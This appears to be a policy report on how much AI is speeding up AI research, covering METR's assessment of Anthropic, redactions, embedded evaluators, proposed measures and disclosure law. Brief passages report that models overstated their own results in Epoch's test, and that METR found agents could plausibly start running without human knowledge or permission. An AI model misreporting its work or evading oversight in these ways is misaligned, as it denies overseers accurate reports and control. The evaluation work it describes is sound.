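METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic also uses in its system cards. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR's alternative analyses gave a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

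In June, Anthropic treated the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time step, but the newer internal models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding these models raised the estimate to 1.9x, from about 1.7x in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

Other checks made the acceleration look smaller. Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the all-developer estimate could be the misleading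 one.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised the team. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out that restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

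METR estimated that about 80% of the increase in October came from AI, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The table below shows the progress multiplier implied by several of METR's estimates of the pace, using METR's 80% and the 50% that Tadepalli treats as an upper limit. The table counts each percentage as a share of the increase.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Progress multiplier if AI's share is 80% | Progress multiplier if AI's share is 50% |
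|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.05x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.2x |
| Main analysis | 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| Highest alternative | 2.9x | 2.52x | 1.95x |

The choice of benchmark analysis affects the multiplier at least as much as the dispute about credit does. Cutting AI's share from 80% to 50% lowers the main estimate from 1.72x to 1.45x. Keeping the share at 80% but using all developers' models lowers it to 1.32x.

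Anthropic's employees also disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could see the company from the inside, so an evaluator with the same access would still have to judge what would have happened without AI.

### How METR's estimate compares with Anthropic's own

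METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version gave the speedup as less than two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

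Anthropic gave METR and the public the same quantity but told the public less about its uncertainty. For example, if the estimate were 1.97x with a standard error of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Trade secrecy explains this omission less well than it explains missing training data, because admitting that the figure might exceed two would not show a competitor how to train a model. But the public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, and a company trying to conceal its doubts would not have shared them with an outside reviewer.

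METR's doubling sounds higher than Anthropic's figure partly because METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's earlier pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would have been without AI. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, its effect on METR's numbers is about 1.8x, which, like Anthropic's figure, is just below two. But METR's estimate was for October and Anthropic's was for August, so the two could agree less closely than they seem to.

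The two organizations differed more clearly on Anthropic's safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, which is a doubling of progress.

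Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold by November. Anthropic had just told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors and safety reviewers were now looking at the same measure, whereas in June investors had been looking at code output.

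Anthropic could still disagree with Cotra, because its policy requires twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If the slow stretch in that period lowered the baseline, a doubling by METR's measure could fall short of a doubling by Anthropic's.

### What a doubling implies about labor

Anthropic's staff also reported, in informal emoji polls on Slack, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, a labor acceleration of 12x would make overall progress about three times as fast, which is at the edge of what METR thought believable.

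Cotra reached a similar labor figure by working backward from the pace of progress. Because larger training runs supply part of that progress, researchers would have to improve algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter about equally. If computing stays fixed, labor then has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra also allowed for diminishing returns, which raised the guess for the necessary labor speedup to about 10 times after several months at the new pace.

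The match between 10x and 12x is weak confirmation, since Cotra considers the 10x figure very uncertain and the 12x figure came from emoji. Taken at face value, however, the figures are evidence against Anthropic's April estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Staff reported an uplift of about 4x in the spring and 12x in October, only a threefold rise, and METR thinks progress had roughly doubled by October.

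### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

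Much of the redacted material concerns what is causing the acceleration. Readers can follow METR's analysis of the benchmark trend, but Cotra notes that they can't see why METR thinks AI is causing most of the continuing acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have helped outsiders judge how much progress speeds up when work does, which is the weakest point in every calculation of this kind.

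Full publication would not have ended the argument, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal." The reason is believable, but outsiders can't test it without reading the redacted passages.

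On November 27, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied for the company, broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions but declining to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and described it as a trade-off the company was still assessing.

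Anthropic's agreement with METR's estimate is useful evidence because a developer trying to stay below its threshold would have preferred a lower one. However, Anthropic was also selling shares that month, and a company doing so has less reason to object when an outsider concludes that its research has doubled in speed.

### How evaluators gained access

METR's earlier work with Anthropic started from arguments Anthropic had written. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public could not. In March, METR (2026) again read an unredacted report when it reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

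The May review of Anthropic's section on automated research also relied on private documents, including the results of internal research tests and of monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed METR (2026) to publish its finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to start with the original.

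In the same month, METR released *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a broader study that did not start from any developer's own argument. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI and how quickly it was improving. METR mainly assessed whether AI agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down.

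None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, although each approved the release of its own private information. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response. Before approving the release of its information, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

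Developers offered closer access in the autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had argued that testing a finished model just before release comes too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. The same objection applies to measuring AI's contribution to research, because a model can do much of its research work before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

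On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees staff-like access as embedded evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less access and more limited rights to publish.

How Anthropic interprets "narrow" will need to be checked. Three weeks after this announcement, METR published an assessment from which Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. If Anthropic counts everything that might help a competitor as a narrow category, the public may not learn much more about research acceleration under the new terms than under the old ones.

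OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for agreeing on the scope of each assessment, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the results. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table compares these terms with METR's earlier arrangements.

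| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring review of Anthropic | Anthropic wrote the argument that METR assessed | Anthropic held a veto and did not use it | Anthropic could block the review |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR | METR, with each developer approving the release of its private information | A developer could leave silently before giving approval |
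| METR's October assessment | METR, though Anthropic could decline requests | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic could stop supplying data |
| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope | The assessor, subject to redactions and requests for delay | Some pilots have fixed terms, such as six weeks for Transluce |

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

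The pilots may also tell outsiders little about how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. OpenAI said they would cover alignment (whether models do what people intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior. Neither assessment would show whether the figures in OpenAI's November report on research acceleration were accurate.

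Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The public knows how much evidence is missing from the October assessment only because METR had a similar right at Anthropic.

### What evaluators can test without the developer's account

Anyone with access to a public model can give it research tasks and score the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report on such tests, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They were also improving on tasks that are harder to score.

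These results offer a rough check on part of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Time horizons previously doubled about every seven months, so a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 1.9 times as fast, the same ratio that METR found in Anthropic's index. The match may be partly luck, since METR changed its tasks and the newer figure covers models from several developers. Still, the evidence for faster progress doesn't come only from scores that Anthropic supplied, although the claim that AI caused it still depends on evidence from inside the company.

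AI models have performed less impressively on tests of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task and already knew about the human method.

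The models' write-ups in Epoch's test also overstated their results. Similar exaggeration could inflate a developer's estimate of AI's contribution when the estimate relies on the model's own ratings, even if every employee is careful. Anthropic relied partly on Claude's ratings when it estimated how much of its research Claude was leading.

Neither kind of test measures how much a model contributes to a company's research. A model that can't invent a good training method may still save researchers weeks by writing the code for methods they invented. The ability to complete a 27-hour task may contribute little if nobody gives the model such tasks or its work has to wait for scarce chips.

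Suppose two companies have the same model, which speeds up any work it handles by a factor of ten. The first company uses it for 30% of its research labor, and the second for 80%. The first finishes its old workload in 73% of the original time and the second in 28%, which gives labor accelerations of about 1.4x and 3.6x. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would be about 1.1 times as fast at the first company and 1.7 times as fast at the second. An outsider who tested the model would get the same scores at both companies.

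Tests of public models may also underestimate how much AI helps a developer's own researchers. Developers keep stronger models for internal use, and Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that they can run any model with vastly more computing power than outsiders can afford.

An ideal assessment would combine tests of the internal models with records of how people use them. METR had internal models to test in the spring and unusually detailed records in the autumn, but it did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself in the October assessment. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access for embedded evaluators. Nobody can repeat an interview-based judgment about credit the way they can rerun a benchmark.

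### Whether evaluators can afford to disagree

Developers can decide whether to invite an evaluator back, and METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it depends on good relationships with companies. A reader of the summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Partly to protect these relationships, METR let companies leave silently. It objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor important to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

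Money is a smaller concern. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic wrote in October that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. Free access could create such a dependence if METR would struggle to do its work without it.

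Evaluators can also have reasons to overstate acceleration. METR exists to warn people about dangerous AI, and its estimate of a doubling attracted far more attention than a finding of no change would have. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, who is now on METR's technical staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026. Researchers are less likely to have gone looking for evidence that surprised them, though they can still misread it.

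METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic and kept its access, which is the best reply to the worry about goodwill. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic did not use its veto. Five months later, Anthropic announced that METR staff were working inside the company. METR then published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had publicly said they had not reached.

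In both cases, though, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. Its criticisms embarrassed the company somewhat but did not require it to delay a model or give up much revenue. No embedded evaluator has yet publicly told a developer that its research is moving too fast to be safe, so nobody knows whether a developer would let an evaluator who did so stay.

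## Better measures and legal duties to report truthfully

Outside evaluators would depend less on developers' goodwill if every developer recorded the same data in the same way and faced penalties for misreporting it. Companies now choose their own measures, and lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for other kinds of statements.

### Measures that are harder to distort

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures related to research automation. Several use records that a company already keeps for other purposes, such as payroll and chip schedules, so staff couldn't easily falsify them without disrupting something else. One of the easiest to collect is the capital share of research spending:

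capital share = research spending on computing ÷ all research spending × 100

The capital share should rise as a company buys more AI labor and less human labor. A developer that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. Doubling the computing budget would raise the share to 86%, but the extra money might pay for a larger training run instead of agents that do research. The company could also report 86% without changing its spending, by leaving out $1 billion of staff pay given as stock. Using the existing tax definition of research spending would make companies easier to compare, but a tax definition did not stop the Chinese companies that relabeled office costs as research.

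Records of how a company divides its chips among different uses would help explain a rising capital share. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the chips that run a company's internal agents with those that serve its customers. If internal use grows faster, automation is a more likely explanation than general business growth. But someone still has to decide whether chips running an experiment that an agent designed and launched count as agent use or experiment use.

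Another proposal is software that records how researchers spend their time, using AI to classify what is on their screens. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. But the result would depend on what the company counts as time spent on AI. Suppose a researcher spends six hours of a 40-hour week instructing agents and ten hours checking the code they write. The share is 40% if the company counts the checking and 15% if it treats checking as ordinary debugging. The software would also not record thinking done away from the computer, and employees may object to it.

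A common set of categories would leave less room for such choices. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Definitions of staff also matter. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so its median researcher may differ a good deal from another company's.

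The table shows how a company could shift six of the proposed measures while keeping accurate records.

| Measure | A choice that makes automation look greater | A choice that makes it look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Leave out pay in shares | Leave out the largest training runs |
| Chips running internal agents | Include experiments that agents launch | Count agents that test products as customer use |
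| Researchers' time | Count code review as time spent on AI | Count it as ordinary coding |
| AI's role in major decisions | Include any decision for which AI drafted a memo | Include only decisions where staff adopted AI's advice unchanged |
| Number of researchers | Move infrastructure staff to another category | Include project managers |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Pick a test on which efficiency improved quickly | Pick one on which it barely improved |

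Chan and colleagues note that researchers, who would report AI's role in major decisions themselves, may understate it to protect their reputations. The number of researchers is hard to interpret even when a company counts it honestly. Researchers can become more valuable as AI takes over other parts of the work, so a company may keep hiring them until automation is nearly complete.

The last measure in the table tracks progress itself. If a company needs half as much computing as a year ago to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled. The result depends on the scale of the comparison. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing. The measure also doesn't show whether AI, people or better data produced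 the gain.

A company would find it harder to distort several of these measures than just one. If it relabeled its agents' chips as experiment chips, for example, the time records would still show researchers supervising agents all day. But most of the measures describe automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important change. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, and then learned to do that too, progress might speed up dramatically while the records hardly changed.

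Some figures are too sensitive to publish, especially how a company divides its chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could release industry-wide totals. But there are so few frontier developers that a total would reveal a lot. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure to get the other's.

### Better surveys and trials

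Only staff can answer some questions, and a third party could ask them at every company in the same words. Redwood Research called for such a survey in April, preferring employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift" to a representative sample. They would misread fewer questions, but people who enjoy forecasting AI may also share assumptions about how fast it is advancing. A surveyor could question both groups and publish the results separately.

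Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how many hours a week AI saves them, but the same answer can imply different speedups. A researcher with a 40-hour week who answers "20" may mean that the week's work would have taken 60 hours without AI, which is a speedup of 1.5x. Or the researcher may mean that AI cut a 40-hour workload to 20 hours and left the rest of the week free, which is a speedup of 2x. A worked example next to the question would make the intended meaning clear, but it would also lengthen the survey, so fewer people would finish it.

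A surveyor can test whether the wording is neutral by giving each half of the staff a different version of the question, but this takes many respondents. If about 30% of staff say yes and each version goes to 50 people, only a gap of roughly 18 percentage points or more could be distinguished from chance. Anthropic's surveys of 16 and 18 people were far too small for this.

Letting people enter any percentage would avoid the problem METR found with Anthropic's broad answer options. The surveyor should publish all the answers, not only how many were above a cutoff. In a small team, colleagues might recognize one another's replies, which is a good reason for an outside organization to hold the raw data. That organization could also follow up with everyone, instead of only with those whose answers were inconvenient.

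Companies could settle their definitions before they see any data. For a survey, that means announcing who will answer, how to treat missing replies and how many yes answers would cross a threshold. For a trend in capabilities, it means naming the baseline period and the date that divides old models from new ones. But definitions go out of date quickly in this field. When a company needs a new one, it could report results under both the old and new definitions for a while, so that outsiders can see how much of a change in the results comes from the definition.

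Randomized periods without AI would give better evidence than any survey, and they would slow research less than one might expect. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who get twice as much done with AI, and it takes AI away from a random 50 of them for two weeks. Those 50 would get half as much done, so the company would lose 2.5% of its research output during that time, or about 0.1% of a year's work. An employer can also assign people to the group without AI, whereas METR had to find volunteers.

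But the 50 researchers would still benefit from tools and results that their colleagues had produced with AI, and they might put off the tasks AI helps with most. The trial would measure how quickly individuals work, and the company would still have to estimate the effect on its overall progress. A gentler version would give a new model to a random half of the teams three weeks late. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the trial would measure only the gain over the previous model.

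Chan and colleagues also propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same research tasks. A developer might hesitate to publish a finding that people with AI did much better than AI alone, because it could undercut the marketing of agents, or a finding that AI alone did best, because the public might worry about jobs and runaway self-improvement.

### An illustration: from code output to a safety report

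Large American companies file a tax form, Schedule M-3, to explain line by line why their taxable profit differs from the profit they report to shareholders. An AI developer could likewise explain why the figure it gives the public differs from the one in its safety report. The table below does this for an imaginary company. It starts with an eightfold rise in code, like the one Anthropic published in June, and uses Kwa's method to convert code into researchers' output and Greenblatt's formula to convert labor into progress. The other numbers are invented.

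| Line | Adjustment | Result | Evidence the company could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code merged per engineer | None | 8x | Code records |
| 2. Same work done in fewer lines | Divide by 1.6, because AI writes longer code | 5x | Outside engineers compare a sample |
| 3. Useful code | Remove a fifth as having little value | 4x | Reviewers rate a random sample |
| 4. Researchers' output | Coding used to take half their time: 4^0.5 | 2x | Time records from before AI |
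| 5. Help with other work | Multiply by 1.1 | 2.2x | A randomized trial |
| 6. Pace of research | Chips for experiments stay fixed: 2.2^0.55 | 1.54x | Records of time spent waiting for chips |
| 7. Overall progress | A third comes from larger training runs, which AI does not speed up | 1.36x | Computing records and test scores |

The company could truthfully report 8x to the public and 1.36x to safety reviewers. With the table, a reader can see how 8x becomes 1.36x and object to a particular line.

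The table still leaves the company some discretion over the result. If the company skips lines 2 and 3, assumes that coding took 70% of researchers' time and uses an exponent of 0.7 on line 6, overall progress comes to 2.3x, above a 2x threshold. If it keeps those lines but uses 30% for coding time and an exponent of 0.3, the result is 1.1x. A company that published the table every year would at least have to explain any change in its assumptions.

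Test scores would be a check on the total. If they showed the company improving 1.6 times as fast as before, more chips, more staff and other changes would have to account for the remaining factor of about 1.18. If they showed it improving only 1.2 times as fast, the company would have to explain what had slowed it down or lower its estimate of AI's contribution.

### Statements to investors

No US law specifically governs claims about AI's contribution to research, but a company that sells shares can be liable for false ones. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without showing that the company meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5 also covers essays, interviews and presentations connected with buying or selling shares, but it requires proof that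 the company acted intentionally or recklessly.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, has already brought cases over exaggerated AI claims. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 Presto Automation settled charges over its claims about an AI system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. The SEC and federal prosecutors also accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases automatically, when workers allegedly did nearly all of them by hand.

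These cases concerned products, but the Nate case closely resembles a false claim about the share of code that AI writes, because in both an investigator can count how much of the work a machine did. A claim about a progress multiplier could not be checked with such a count.

Courts treat an estimate like that as an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that investors can sue over an opinion in a registration statement if the company did not sincerely hold it, or if it left out facts about its basis that made the opinion misleading. A company that told investors AI had doubled its pace could therefore face liability if its only evidence was an informal poll it had not mentioned. Disclosing the poll would greatly reduce that risk.

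In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer therefore takes a greater legal risk by publishing one impressive number without its context than by publishing nothing, which discourages disclosure.

Securities law mainly discourages overstatement, because the investors who sue have usually paid too much for their shares. Someone who sold shares for too little after a company played down its progress could also bring a claim under Rule 10b-5, but someone who was worried about safety and had traded no shares could not.

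### What Anthropic's prospectus says

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, carries the standard notice that regulators have not judged whether the prospectus is accurate. The threat of lawsuits is supposed to be the main incentive for accuracy.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic described AI's part in its research as a danger to the business. Anthropic wrote that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research," and that models that misbehaved could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. The passage contains no figure, so an investor could prove it false only by showing that AI's share had stopped growing.

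AI research was also part of the case for buying the shares. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger of AI quite a lot to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

The most specific statement changed within weeks. An amended prospectus warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold for a doubling of AI progress. On November 10, nine days before trading began, Anthropic amended it again to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models," not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, gave Anthropic's uncertain judgment that this model had not met the threshold.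 Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also takes future models into account.

However, someone who read only the system card could have missed the more important conclusion. A safety reviewer and an investor who each read the document meant for them would have got different answers about the same threshold, with the investor getting the more alarming one this time.

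Securities law gave Anthropic a good reason to update the prospectus. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court let investors sue because the company had allegedly presented a risk as hypothetical after it had already occurred. Once Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold, leaving "may imminently meet" in the prospectus could have misled buyers in the same way. The admission is evidence that a developer will report crossing a threshold when silence is legally risky. It is weaker evidence that a developer will report unwelcome news, because many investors would have been pleased to hear that research was speeding up.

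A forecast in an IPO prospectus also carries more legal risk than one made later. Congress gave public companies protection for forecasts with proper warnings, but excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had a reason to explain that its conclusion depended on future models.

The figures in Anthropic's June essay were subject to much weaker legal constraints than figures in a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) had announced its draft filing three days earlier under Rule 135, which allows little more than notice of a planned offering. The essay was a separate publication, so an investor who felt misled by the eightfold code figure would have to rely on Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness. Anthropic's warning that the figure overstated the productivity gain would make that very difficult. Publishing the same figure in the prospectus without the warning would have been riskier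 for Anthropic.

### Statements about safety

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also must not misrepresent whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These larger developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, where most research automation happens.

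It is debatable whether an estimate of research speed counts as a statement about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model escaping its developer's control, but not faster research. The rule about safety frameworks fits better. If a developer's framework sets a threshold for research automation and the developer falsely claims to have applied it, the state would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

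SB 53 exempts a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out the company's doubt about whether the research speedup was below 2x. The public wording would probably still qualify for the exemption, because it matched the company's central estimate. Leaving out that much doubt would have been harder to defend in a prospectus.

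The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of that size would matter mostly for the publicity.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

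The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask providers of general-purpose models for documents and information, and can fine those that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rule covers figures that are too high or too low, but only those a company gives the Commission. The Commission does not have to publish the answers.

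| Rule | Statements it covers | Does it discourage overstating AI's contribution? | Does it discourage understating it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Registration statements | Yes, with no need to prove intent | Only if it hides a risk that hurts buyers |
| Rule 10b-5 | Any statement connected with trading shares | Yes, if intentional or reckless | Rarely, since a seller would have to sue |
| SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks | In principle, but a state has little reason to pursue it | Yes, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
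| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Information given to the Commission | Yes | Yes |

In the United States, developers face more legal risk from overstating AI's contribution in statements to investors than from understating it. A shareholder lawsuit can cost a company far more than a state fine. Shareholders also have a financial reason to sue, whereas a state attorney general has to choose to spend time on a technical dispute. A developer that considered only legal risk would keep its estimates low or vague.

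### Why "uplift" is hard to challenge

All of these rules require somebody to show that a statement was false or misleading, and a claim about something like "uplift" can be true in one sense of the word and false in another. Suppose a company tells investors that AI gives its staff a fourfold uplift, meaning that their current tasks would take four times as long without it. It then tells regulators that uplift is modest, meaning that AI helps about as much as if everyone worked 1.5 times as fast. Both statements could be accurate. To show that the statement they received was misleading, an investor would have to prove that reasonable people understood "uplift" in the second sense, and a regulator would have to prove that they understood it in the first.

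Words such as "meaningfully" and "significantly" make a developer's claims harder to challenge legally. American courts often dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" because they assume no reasonable investor relies on it. A regulator would also struggle to disprove a claim that AI is not yet accelerating research "dramatically." Developers may need such hedges to describe AI's contribution honestly, but the hedges can also make their statements impossible to disprove.

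A legal definition would help more than a larger fine. Since 2003, the SEC has required public companies that publicize a customized profit figure to publish the closest standard figure beside it and show numerically how the two differ. Lawmakers could require the same of AI developers. A company could still announce that it writes eight times as much code, but it would also have to publish its estimate of overall progress and show how it got from one figure to the other. However, accountants had agreed on a standard definition of profit long before the SEC's rule, and there is no standard definition of AI's contribution to research.

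### Whistleblowers

Often only employees could know that a published figure contradicts internal evidence. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they tell managers or the authorities about a violation or a substantial danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. An engineer who helped with a productivity survey might fall outside that group, although the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably suspects a breach of the law.

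The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, but SB 53 offers no such award. An employee who reveals that a company exaggerated to investors could therefore receive a large payment, while one who reveals that a safety report understated the speed of research would take a similar career risk for no payment.

Vague language also weakens whistleblowing. If a company announces that 80% of its merged code came from AI when the true figure was 60%, an employee can show the authorities the discrepancy. But an employee who believes that the company chose a misleading definition of uplift has only an opinion to report, and may not be sure that anyone broke the law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would help in some of these cases by giving federal protection to people who report AI dangers as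 well as legal violations.

### Proposed duties to report

OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It called its own methods preliminary and hoped to encourage shared standards of measurement. More useful measures, such as agents' success rate, take a lot of work to develop.

A duty to report would reduce the advantage of staying silent, and it would apply to competitors who currently publish little. Without common definitions, though, each company could comply using whichever measures suited it. OpenAI also wants to balance transparency against protecting proprietary information. That is reasonable, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence for the same reason.

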